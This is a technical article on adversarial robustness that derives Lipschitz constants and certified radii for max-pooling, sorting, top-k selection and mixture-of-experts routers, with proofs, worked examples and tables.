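# Adversarial robustness and Lipschitz continuity of max-pooling, sorting and top-k selection

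## Lipschitz constants, robustness certificates and rank-based operations

A rank-based operation is a step in a neural network whose output depends on how its inputs rank by size. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a window, a sorting layer arranges values from largest to smallest, and top-k selection keeps the k largest entries and drops the rest. These operations appear in image classifiers, object detectors and large language models. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep its prediction when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Rank-based operations matter for robustness because such a change can reverse the order of two nearly equal values, which barely affects the output of some operations but makes the output of others jump.

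The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a classifier's Lipschitz constant is known, a short calculation gives a certificate, which is a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the predicted class.

### Perturbations and norms

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x that makes a network err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two research groups described such changes independently in 2013 and 2014. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks by treating the search for a harmful input as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They also calculated upper bounds on the networks'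 Lipschitz constants and found that these bounds were very large.

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a norm, a rule for measuring its length. Suppose an image has two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and a perturbation δ adds 0.3 to the first and subtracts 0.4 from the second. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.4. Both are ℓp norms, defined by ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit as p → ∞.

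The choice of norm matters more as the input grows. A change of 0.01 to every one of the 3,072 colour values in a 32×32 image has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. A robustness radius is therefore hard to interpret without its norm, and an ℓ2 radius is not directly comparable with an ℓ∞ radius.

The perturbation set for a budget ε contains every δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε for which x + δ is still a valid image. An attack searches this set for the δ that maximizes an objective such as the classification loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient of that objective and projects the result back into the set if the step has left it. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, run 40 such steps when they test object detectors.

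### The Lipschitz constant and its composition

A function f is L-Lipschitz in a given norm if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds, and it depends on the norm. For example, if a function adds the two pixels of the earlier image, raising both by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.2. This perturbation has size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and about 0.141 in ℓ2, so the ratio of output change to perturbation size is 2 in ℓ∞ and √2 in ℓ2. No other perturbation gives a larger ratio in either norm, so these ratios are the function's Lipschitz constants.

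For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the ℓ2 constant is the largest singular value of W, and the ℓ∞ constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. ReLU, the common activation that sets negative values to zero, has constant 1. Published values can be too high even for simple functions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, where earlier papers gave 1 for both. The earlier values are valid upper bounds, but overestimating L makes the certificate smaller than necessary. Underestimating L would make the certificate false.

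A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If two inputs are a distance d apart, a first layer with constant L₁ leaves them at most L₁d apart, and a second layer with constant L₂ leaves them at most L₂L₁d apart. Ten layers with constant 2 therefore give a bound of 1,024, while layers with constant 1 give a bound of 1 at any depth. If a network adds the outputs of parallel branches, the bound is the sum of the branches' constants. If it concatenates the outputs of two branches, the bound in the ℓp norm is (L₁^p + L₂^p)^(1/p), which is √2 in ℓ2 when both constants are 1.

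These rules give upper bounds that can be far above the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, warn that this looseness can reduce a certificate to almost nothing. Computing the exact constant of a deep network is intractable, so designers who want certificates usually build the network from layers that each have constant 1, chosen to keep the product close to the true constant.

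That approach does not extend to every architecture. Ordinary dot-product attention, the central component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### From an output margin to a certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The output margin m is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. Suppose the scores are L-Lipschitz in ℓp and a perturbation δ changes the prediction from class y to class j.

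1. Before the perturbation, the score of y exceeded the score of j by at least m. Afterwards, the score of j is at least as high as that of y. The two scores have closed a gap of at least m.
2. The cheapest way to close the gap is to split it evenly, with y falling by m/2 and j rising by m/2. In ℓp this movement has length (2 · (m/2)^p)^(1/p) = 2^(1/p) · m/2.
3. The whole score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖_p. The prediction can therefore change only if L‖δ‖_p is at least 2^(1/p) · m/2.

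It follows that the prediction holds for every perturbation with

‖δ‖_p < (2^(1/p)/2) · m/L.

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The factor in front is 0.707 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ∞. With a margin of 1.0 and L = 4 in ℓ2, the radius is 0.707 × 1.0/4 = 0.177. If L were 4 in ℓ∞, the ℓ∞ radius would be 0.125. Once L is known, the calculation needs only the scores from one forward pass.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove this result in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. They add that m and L alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because some L-Lipschitz function reaches a tie at exactly this distance. A larger radius for the same margin requires a smaller L or more information about the network.

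A large margin alone does not prove robustness, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. By the inequality above, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

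To compare whole networks, researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. It is a lower bound on the share that is truly robust, because a network's prediction may stay the same well beyond the radius that anyone can prove. The usual ℓ2 radius for Lipschitz networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, and a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.20 to reach it. At this radius, Hu and colleagues report 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.7% ordinary accuracy, for a network trained with additional generated images. At three times the radius, certified accuracy drops to 55.8%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, their best network reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 and 57.0% ordinary accuracy.

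### Max-pooling, sorting and top-k selection

The vector x = (4, 1, 3, 2) illustrates each operation. Its order statistics, the entries sorted from largest to smallest, are x_(1) = 4, x_(2) = 3, x_(3) = 2 and x_(4) = 1.

Max-pooling returns the largest entry in each window of its input. For example, it maps (1, 4, 3, 2) to (4, 3) when the windows are (1, 4) and (3, 2). For images, the windows are small squares that often overlap.

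Sorting the whole vector gives (4, 3, 2, 1). GroupSort, the activation function that networks use in practice, sorts only within small groups, and MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. MaxMin leaves x unchanged because both pairs are already in descending order, but it would turn (1, 4, 3, 2) into (4, 1, 3, 2).

Top-k selection has two outputs that are easy to confuse. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (2025) shows both for this same vector with k = 2. The mask, (1, 0, 1, 0), marks the two largest entries. The kept values, (4, 0, 3, 0), are the elementwise product of the mask and the input. The selection gap γ is the smallest selected entry minus the largest unselected one, here 3 − 2 = 1.

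The operations behave differently when two entries are nearly tied. In the table below, the last entry increases by 0.02, from 2.99 to 3.01, and overtakes the third.

| Operation | Output for (4, 1, 3, 2.99) | Output for (4, 1, 3, 3.01) | Output change in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling, windows of two | (4, 3) | (4, 3.01) | 0.01 |
| Sorting | (4, 3, 2.99, 1) | (4, 3.01, 3, 1) | 0.014 |
| Top-2 mask | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1.41 |
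| Top-2 kept values | (4, 0, 3, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 3.01) | 4.25 |

The kept values moved more than 200 times as far as the input. This ratio grows without bound as the values approach a tie, because the jump stays near 4.24 while the input change shrinks. *Fast, Differentiable and Sparse Top-k* (Sander, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2023) notes that top-k selection is discontinuous, and *Fast LapSum* (2026) cites this discontinuity as the reason the hard version is harmful in training. One example cannot show that max-pooling and sorting are safe for all inputs, so that claim needs a proof.

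Current networks use max-pooling, sorting and top-k selection, sometimes in the same network. The object detector YOLO26, released in January 2026, contains a block called SPPF that pools the same feature map over regions of several sizes. In the code of an earlier version, YOLOv5, this block uses a 5×5 max-pool with stride 1. YOLO26 ends with top-k selection. Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026) report in *YOLO26* that it keeps the candidate detections with the highest classification scores, whereas older versions compared overlapping boxes and discarded duplicates. Sorting layers appear mostly in networks designed for robustness. Lébé and colleagues replaced every ReLU in the detector SSD with GroupSort but kept one overlapping 3×3 max-pool.

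Large language models rely on top-k selection more heavily. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a mixture of experts (MoE), a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. In each of the 40 layers, the router picks 6 of 384 experts per token, in addition to one expert that always runs. The router ranks the experts by their scores plus a correction that balances the load, but weights their outputs by the uncorrected scores, so the selection gap has to be measured with the corrected scores. In all but the first two layers, attention also selects 512 stored entries from the context. Most layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the first half of the network, one layer selects and the next five reuse its choice, so a single flipped selection affects six layers.

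### Certificates and failed attacks

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example. A successful attack gives an upper bound on that distance because it finds an adversarial example. A failed attack gives neither bound, since a better search, perhaps with a different objective, step size or number of steps, may succeed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, which mislead gradient-based attacks without making the network robust, and that researchers defeated them with attacks adapted to each defence. A later group did the same to thirteen newer defences. Hard top-k selection can accidentally obstruct an attack in a similar way. Its mask stays constant until two entries swap, so the gradient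 carries no information about the swap, and PGD may miss an adversarial example just beyond it.

Certificates and attacks often give very different estimates of robustness. *Double Down on Defense*, a 2026 evaluation of perceptual hashes (short codes that identify similar images), found a mean certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.3 across eight hashes, although attacks often failed at much larger perturbations. Either the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak, but the gap alone is not enough to tell which.

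A certificate covers one norm and guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large certified radius. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, adds that the certified input may already be the product of an attack. The program that computes the certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier for which researchers constructed a model with 98.42% certified accuracy on handwritten digits at radius 1.58, then found adversarial examples inside that radius. A common source of such errors is the power method, which approaches a layer's largest singular value from below. Stopping it early underestimates L and inflates every radius.

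Certificates can also be computed without Lipschitz constants. Bound propagation tracks the possible range of every internal value, and randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over predictions on noisy copies of the input. In the margin certificate, however, a rank-based operation affects the radius only through its Lipschitz constant. An operation with constant 1 would leave the radius of 0.177 in the earlier example unchanged, and one with constant 3 would reduce it to 0.059. A discontinuous operation has no finite constant, so the formula cannot certify any positive radius.

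## How to tell whether a rank-based operation is Lipschitz

A rank-based operation is Lipschitz if it returns sorted values, but generally not if it returns positions or uses them to switch something on or off.

A two-entry input shows the difference between sorting and top-1 selection. Suppose the input changes from (2.00, 1.99) to (1.99, 2.00), a distance of √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014. Sorting returns (2.00, 1.99) both times. Top-1 selection, which keeps the largest entry and sets the other to zero, changes its output from (2, 0) to (0, 2), a distance of 2.83, or 200 times the input change. If the larger entry is 2 and the two entries differ by g, this ratio is 2/g. It grows without limit as g shrinks, so top-1 selection has no finite Lipschitz constant.

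### Values and positions

*Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three outputs of ordering a vector. For x = (4, 1, 3, 2), the sort is (4, 3, 2, 1). The argsort lists the original positions of those sorted values, (1, 3, 4, 2). The rank lists each entry's place in the order, (1, 4, 2, 3). As functions of x, the sort is continuous and piecewise linear, while the rank is piecewise constant and has jumps.

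Rank numbers jump because they count comparisons. *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization* (2025) writes the rank of an entry as the share of the other d − 1 entries that are smaller:

ρ_i(x) = (1/(d−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} 1[x_j < x_i],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. For the vector above this gives (1, 0, 2/3, 1/3). When two entries next to each other in the order change places, the comparison between them reverses and both rank numbers move by 1/(d−1), however small the change in the input.

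An operation that depends only on the order of its input values is either constant or not Lipschitz. Suppose it gives different outputs for the vectors x and x′. Dividing both vectors by 1,000 preserves the order of the values in each, so the outputs don't change, but the inputs are 1,000 times closer together. Dividing by larger numbers makes the ratio of output change to input change arbitrarily large, so no Lipschitz constant can bound it.

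Gradients are not enough to tell whether a rank-based operation is Lipschitz. The gradient of the rank is zero wherever it exists. Keeping the top k values in place and setting the rest to zero has a Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) with ones and zeros on the diagonal, so its norm is 1. Estimating Lipschitz constants from gradients at sampled inputs would therefore give 0 and 1, although neither operation has a finite constant. For a piecewise linear function, the largest Jacobian norm equals the Lipschitz constant only if the function is continuous. Sorting is continuous, and its Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which rearranges a vector without changing its length.

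### Why order statistics and sorting never stretch distances

Zhang and colleagues state without proof that every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) proves it by counting coordinates. In the notation used here, the proof starts with an x′ that differs from x by at most ε in every coordinate.

1. At least k entries of x are as large as x_(k) or larger.
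2. Each of them falls by at most ε, so at least k entries of x′ are at least x_(k) − ε.
3. The k-th largest entry of x′ is therefore at least x_(k) − ε.
4. Exchanging x and x′ gives the reverse inequality, so the two order statistics differ by at most ε.

For example, changing (4, 1, 3, 2) to (3.4, 1.6, 2.4, 2.6) moves every entry by 0.6 and reverses the order of the last two. The sorted vector changes from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (3.4, 2.6, 2.4, 1.6), and none of its entries moves by more than 0.6. The Lipschitz constant cannot be below 1, because raising every input by ε raises every order statistic by ε. The bound of 1 also holds in every other ℓp norm, since no coordinate of a perturbation exceeds its ℓp norm.

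A formula gives the same result. The k-th largest entry is

x_(k) = max over all sets J of k entries of (min of x_i for i in J).

Each entry is a 1-Lipschitz function of the vector, and the maximum or minimum of 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula built from maximums and minimums to prove that the k-th largest router score is continuous. The printed formula swaps the maximum and minimum, which gives the k-th smallest entry, but the continuity argument works for both.

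The counting proof also shows that sorting is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, since it bounds the change in every entry of the sorted vector. In ℓ2 it gives only a Lipschitz constant of √d, because it bounds the change in each of the d entries separately by the length of the perturbation. A swapping argument reduces the constant to 1.

Take two vectors x and y, and rearrange the coordinates of both in the same way so that x is in descending order. This leaves the distance between them unchanged. If y is not yet in descending order, some neighbouring pair has y_i < y_{i+1} while x_i ≥ x_{i+1}. Swap these two entries of y. Before the swap, the differences between the vectors at the two positions are x_i − y_i and x_{i+1} − y_{i+1}. Afterwards they are x_i − y_{i+1} and x_{i+1} − y_i. The new differences have the same sum as the old ones and lie between them. Because |t|^p is convex for p ≥ 1, moving two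 numbers closer together while holding their sum fixed cannot increase the sum of their p-th powers, so the swap cannot increase the ℓp distance. With entries 4 and 1 in x and 1 and 3 in y, for instance, the differences go from 3 and −2 to 1 and 0. Finitely many swaps put y in order, which proves

‖sort(x) − sort(y)‖_p ≤ ‖x − y‖_p.

*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) gives a shorter proof for ℓ2. The squared distance between x and y is ‖x‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩ + ‖y‖². Sorting both vectors preserves their norms and, by the rearrangement inequality, cannot decrease the inner product ⟨x, y⟩, so it cannot increase the distance. The general ℓp result is older than its use in neural networks. *Joint degree distributions of preferential attachment random graphs* (2014) credits it to a 2001 theorem of Lieb and Loss and applies it to infinite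 sequences.

Sorting within separate groups is also 1-Lipschitz because the p-th powers of the distances add up across groups. Returning only the k largest values, in descending order, is 1-Lipschitz because dropping entries from a vector of differences cannot increase its norm. Max-pooling over separate windows is 1-Lipschitz because it applies this operation with k = 1 to each window. Overlapping windows can copy one input into several outputs, which can make the constant larger than 1.

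### Classification of common operations

The table applies the test to the vector (4, 1, 3, 2). The constants hold over all inputs.

| Operation | Output | Lipschitz? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 4 | Yes, constant 1 in every ℓp | Order statistic |
| Median | 2.5 | Yes, constant at most 1 in every ℓp | Order statistic, or the average of two |
| Top-2 values, sorted | (4, 3) | Yes, constant 1 in every ℓp | First two entries of the sort |
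| Argmax | 1 | No | Position |
| Rank numbers | (1, 4, 2, 3) | No | Positions |
| Top-2 mask | (1, 0, 1, 0) | No | Positions |
| Top-2 values, kept in place | (4, 0, 3, 0) | No | Positions decide which values become zero |
| Top-2 gating with softmax weights | (0.73, 0, 0.27, 0) | No | An entry enters or leaves with positive weight |
| Top-2 gating, weights measured from the third-largest value | (2, 0, 1, 0) | Yes, constant 2 in ℓ∞ | An entry enters or leaves with zero weight |

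The term "top-k" covers both Lipschitz and non-Lipschitz operations. Software libraries typically return the k largest values together with their indices. Using only the sorted values is a Lipschitz operation, but using the indices to build a mask or choose an expert usually is not. The activation function in k-winners-take-all networks, which keeps the top values in their original positions, is discontinuous.

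The test applies to the function, however the code computes it. A max-pooling routine may find the position of the largest entry and then copy that entry. This causes no jump, because tied positions hold the same value. The output can jump when the position is used to look up something else, such as an expert's output or a stored attention entry. Tie-breaking rules do not prevent this, because they set the output only at the tie itself and do not change the outputs on either side.

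A later step can also cancel a jump, so a network can be continuous even if one of its operations is not. For example, the sum of the values that a top-k mask keeps, x_(1) + … + x_(k), is the same whichever of two tied entries the mask selects, and it is Lipschitz with constant k in ℓ∞.

### When a changed selection causes no jump

A mixture-of-experts layer computes f(x) = Σ g_i(x)E_i(x), where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight, or gate. The usual top-k gate applies a softmax to the k selected scores and gives every other expert weight zero. Suppose experts i and j tie for the last place. Since their scores are equal, whichever one the router selects receives the same weight g, and the weights of the other experts do not depend on the choice. Replacing i with j therefore changes the layer's output by

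g · ‖E_i(x) − E_j(x)‖.

This jump vanishes if the two experts produce the same output or if g = 0. Ordinary training does not make two experts produce the same output wherever their scores tie, so a continuous design must give an expert zero weight at the point where it enters or leaves the selection.

*ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) gives an example with two experts. When the softmax scores change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), top-1 routing changes the weights from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). *ReMoE* instead applies a ReLU to each router score, so an expert switches on or off only when its own score passes zero. The weights can then go from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), a change as small as the one in the scores. The drawback is that the number of active experts varies, because the gate no longer compares the scores with each other.

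The operation in the last row of the table still selects experts by comparing scores, and it weights each selected expert by the amount its score exceeds the (k+1)-th largest score. The lowest-scoring selected expert therefore has weight γ, the selection gap, which is zero at a tie. In ℓ∞ the Lipschitz constant is 2, because a perturbation can raise a selected score and lower the (k+1)-th largest by the same amount.

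Tran Huu and colleagues start from an existing top-k router and let additional experts in before they reach the threshold. An unselected expert with score z_i gets the value u = (z_i − z_(k) + ε)/ε, where z_(k) is the k-th largest score and ε is the width of a band below it. At the bottom of the band u is 0, and at a tie with the k-th score it is 1. The method multiplies the expert's unnormalized softmax weight by

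u^a / (u^a + (1−u)^b).

Each expert enters with weight zero, and two tied experts both have full weight, so swapping their ranks does not change the output. More than k experts run near a tie.

A continuous gate can still lack a finite Lipschitz constant. The method allows any positive exponents a and b, but if a is below 1, the factor grows like u^a near zero and its slope there is infinite. With a = b = 1, the factor is u, and its slope with respect to the score difference is 1/ε, or 100 for a band of width 0.01. If a gate stays between 0 and 1 and has constant L_g, and its expert has constant L_E and outputs with norm at most B, then their product has a constant of at most L_E + B·L_g. Narrow bands and large expert outputs can make a continuous layer almost as sensitive as a discontinuous one. Other continuous substitutes for top-k have the same trade-off between sharpness and slope.

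### The selection gap as a stability guarantee

Hard top-k selection jumps only where scores tie, so it is stable at any input where the selection gap γ is large enough. Yu, Wang and Chen (2026) state in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* that the selected set stays the same if γ is positive and every score changes by less than γ/2.

The proof compares an arbitrary selected entry with an arbitrary unselected one. Before the change, the selected entry is at least s_(k), and the unselected entry is at most s_(k+1) = s_(k) − γ. After the change, the selected entry is above s_(k) − γ/2, and the unselected entry is below s_(k) − γ + γ/2 = s_(k) − γ/2, so the selected entry is still larger. This holds for every such pair, so the selected set does not change.

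The selected set does not change if the score vector moves by less than γ/√2 in ℓ2. To change the set, a perturbation δ must satisfy δ_j − δ_i ≥ γ for some selected i and unselected j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ_j − δ_i is at most √2 · ‖δ‖₂, so ‖δ‖₂ must be at least γ/√2. Neither this bound nor the ℓ∞ bound of γ/2 can be improved, because lowering the k-th score by γ/2 and raising the (k+1)-th by γ/2 creates a tie and attains both bounds. The same factors appear in the certified-radius formula, with the output margin in place of the selection gap.

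With k = 2, the vector (4, 1, 3, 2) has γ = 3 − 2 = 1, so the selected pair stays the same if each score changes by less than 0.5 or if the ℓ2 norm of the change is less than 0.707. For (4, 1, 3, 2.99), γ is 0.01 and these limits fall to 0.005 and 0.007.

The lemma limits movement of the scores, whereas an attacker perturbs the input. If the scores are L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 as a function of the input, the selection holds for input perturbations below γ/(√2·L). When each score is a linear function with weight vector w_i plus a constant, the exact distance from the input to the nearest change of selection is the smallest value of

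(s_i − s_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖₂

over all selected i and unselected j. The nearest change need not involve the runner-up. Suppose the top expert leads the second by 0.2 and the third by 1.0, and the corresponding weight vectors differ by 0.1 and 5. The second expert takes over at a distance of 2, but the third does so at a distance of only 0.2.

Yu and colleagues add that the lemma applies before capacity limits. In systems that cap the number of tokens an expert may process, other tokens in the batch can displace a token from an expert even when that token's scores have not changed.

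When γ is near zero, the guarantee covers only very small perturbations. The selection may still survive a large one, such as adding 10 to every score, which changes no comparison. If the selection does change, more than one item may change, because γ measures only the distance between the k-th and (k+1)-th scores, and several others may lie close to them. Tran Huu and colleagues show that such multiple ties are comparatively rare when router scores are linear in the input. Exact ties have zero volume, but the points within ε of a two-way tie fill a share of a large ball of radius R that scales with ε/R. For three-way ties, the share scales with (ε/R)². γ also doesn't measure how much the old and new experts' outputs differ.

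*Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (Gu, 2026) measured the last of these limits in OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model that selects 8 of 64 experts in each of 16 layers. Gu simulated storing the model's attention cache at 4-bit precision, which slightly disturbs the router's inputs. A small selection gap predicted reasonably well that the set of experts had changed, with an AUC of 0.772. (AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Among the tokens whose experts had changed, the gap did not predict whether restoring the original routing would reduce the model's error (AUC 0.490). About 57% of the changes were harmful. These figures describe accidental rounding errors, whereas an attacker could search for harmful changes.

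### Continuity in the inputs, in the weights and on average

"Continuous" can refer to several properties of a top-k router. A robustness certificate requires continuity in the input, with the trained weights held fixed. Theories of training and estimation often concern continuity in the weights for a fixed input. Both properties fail at a tie, but a third can still hold: a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the output on average over the data.

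Suppose a router on the interval from 0 to 1 sends inputs up to a threshold θ to an expert that always returns 0, and inputs above θ to one that always returns 1. With θ = 0.50, moving an input from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the output by 1, because the function is discontinuous in its input at θ. For the fixed input 0.505, moving θ from 0.50 to 0.51 also changes the output by 1. But if the inputs are uniformly distributed, this change in θ affects only 1% of them. The root-mean-square change in output is therefore √0.01 = 0.1, and it goes to zero as the two thresholds approach each other.

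He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, prove a general version for routers with linear scores. They need two conditions. The weight vectors of any two experts must differ by at least a distance r, which keeps the boundaries between experts well defined. The data must also not concentrate near any boundary: for every unit vector a, every number b and every t > 0,

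P(|a·X + b| ≤ t) ≤ C·t.

Under these conditions, changing the router's weights from θ to a nearby θ′ changes the gate by at most C(‖θ − θ′‖/r)^(1/2) in root mean square, where C grows with the number of experts. As in the example, the gate changes abruptly on a band of inputs whose probability is proportional to the change in the weights, and the root-mean-square change scales with the square root of that probability. The bound is weaker than Lipschitz continuity, even on average, because √t has infinite slope at zero.

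He and colleagues also prove that the average difference between two routed functions cannot be replaced by their largest difference at any input. If distance is measured by the largest difference, no finite collection of functions contains a close approximation to every function that a top-k router can produce, even with bounded weights and constant experts. In the one-dimensional example, any two different thresholds give functions that differ by 1 somewhere, so the function for one threshold does not approximate the function for any other, however close the thresholds are.

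*Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo, 2026) handles the same discontinuity without assuming anything about how the data lie around the boundaries. On n fixed training inputs, a suitably simple family of routers can produce only a limited number of selection patterns. Within each pattern, the selected experts are fixed and the model varies smoothly with its weights. Counting the patterns and bounding the error within each one gives a bound with nearly the same learning rate as for a mixture that uses every expert, plus a term for the number of patterns. This bound applies to prediction error on unperturbed inputs, so it does not limit the damage from an adversarial change.

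He and colleagues' data condition has limited use in robustness. In a layer with a linear router, it implies that the share of inputs within distance ε of any one boundary is at most proportional to ε, which limits how many inputs an attacker could push across that boundary. It does not identify those inputs or certify any single one. The condition also excludes every distribution that gives positive probability to a single point, because a boundary can pass through that point. It therefore excludes text of bounded length, which has finitely many possible token sequences, and images with 8-bit pixel values.

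## Choosing a pooling layer and computing its Lipschitz constant

Max-pooling over non-overlapping windows has Lipschitz constant 1, but when windows overlap, a change in one input can change several outputs. If m is the largest number of windows that contain the same input, the constant in ℓp is m^(1/p).

### The constant of max-pooling with overlapping windows

The proof adds up how far the outputs can move when a perturbation δ changes the input.

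1. The output of a window is an order statistic, so it moves by at most the largest |δ_i| in that window.
2. The p-th power of this movement is at most the sum of |δ_i|^p over the window.
3. Adding these sums over all windows counts each |δ_i|^p at most m times, so the p-th powers of all the output movements add up to at most m · ‖δ‖_p^p.
4. Taking the p-th root gives a total movement of at most m^(1/p) · ‖δ‖_p.

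In ℓ∞ the constant is 1 for any overlap, because no output moves further than the largest change to a single input.

For square windows with side k and stride s (the distance from one window to the next), m = ⌈k/s⌉², where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Along one axis, a pixel is in the windows that start at the pixel itself or at one of the k − 1 positions before it. Windows start only at multiples of s, and at most ⌈k/s⌉ of these k positions are multiples of s. The same count applies along the other axis, so m is its square. For rectangular windows, m is the product of the counts along the two axes.

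| Windows | m | Constant in ℓ1 | Constant in ℓ2 | Constant in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, stride 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3×3, stride 1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 5×5, stride 1 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 1 |

A 5×5 map of zeros with a 1 at its centre attains these values for the 3×3 windows. With stride 2, all four windows contain the centre, so raising it by 0.1 raises all four outputs by 0.1. The output moves an ℓ2 distance of √(4 · 0.1²) = 0.2, twice the input change. With stride 1, all nine windows contain the centre, and the output moves by 0.3.

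Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove the ℓ2 case from the Jacobian. Each row corresponds to one window, and its only nonzero entry is a 1 in the column of that window's largest input. The columns are therefore orthogonal, and the largest singular value is the square root of the largest number of 1s in any column. This value is √m when an input is the largest in all m of its windows. Since max-pooling is continuous and piecewise linear, its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm.

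The formula for m applies only when the map is large enough to hold all the overlapping windows. A 5×5 pool with stride 1 and padding on a 4×4 map has only 16 outputs, so its ℓ2 constant is 4 instead of 5.

Multiplying the constants of consecutive pools can overstate their combined constant much more. The SPPF block in YOLOv5 applies its 5×5 pool three times in a row. Two applications are equivalent to one 9×9 pool and three to one 13×13 pool, so the constants after each step are 5, 9 and 13. Multiplication gives 5, 25 and 125. The block then concatenates its input with all three results, so its exact ℓ2 constant on a large map is √(1 + 25 + 81 + 169) ≈ 16.6, while the layer-by-layer calculation gives about 128.

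### How ignoring the overlap produces false certificates

Avant and Morgansen warn that the literature sometimes overlooks overlap. Treating an overlapping pool as 1-Lipschitz inflates every certified ℓ2 radius by a factor of √m, and these factors multiply across layers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has three 3×3 max-pools with stride 2, so the mistake would enlarge its radii by a factor of eight.

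Such a certificate can fail on the 5×5 map from above. Suppose the score of class A is half the sum of the four pooled outputs, which is a linear layer with ℓ2 constant 1, and class B always has a score of 2.2. The score of A is 2.0, so the classifier predicts B with a margin of 0.2. Assuming a constant of 1 for the pool gives a certified radius of 0.707 × 0.2 = 0.141. But raising the centre pixel by 0.11, which is within that radius, raises A's score to 2.22 and changes the prediction. The correct constant of 2 gives a valid radius of 0.071.

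The same error inflates certified accuracy. In a network whose other layers are all 1-Lipschitz, a 3×3 pool with stride 1 raises the margin required to certify a radius of 36/255 from 0.20 to 0.60. An evaluation that ignored the overlap between pooling windows would wrongly count every correctly classified image with a margin between these values as certified.

Lébé and colleagues correctly account for an overlapping pool in LipSSD, an object detector they built from Lipschitz layers. They replace the original detector's convolutions with 1-Lipschitz ones and most of its max-pools with ℓ2-norm pooling, which outputs the Euclidean length of each window. They keep one 3×3 max-pool with stride 1, partly for fidelity to the original, and count it as 3-Lipschitz. LipSSD makes predictions from six feature maps of different sizes. The first branches off before this pool, so only the bounds for the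 other five include the factor of 3.

Dividing the pool's output by 3 would give it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but this alone would not enlarge the certified radius, because the margin would also shrink.

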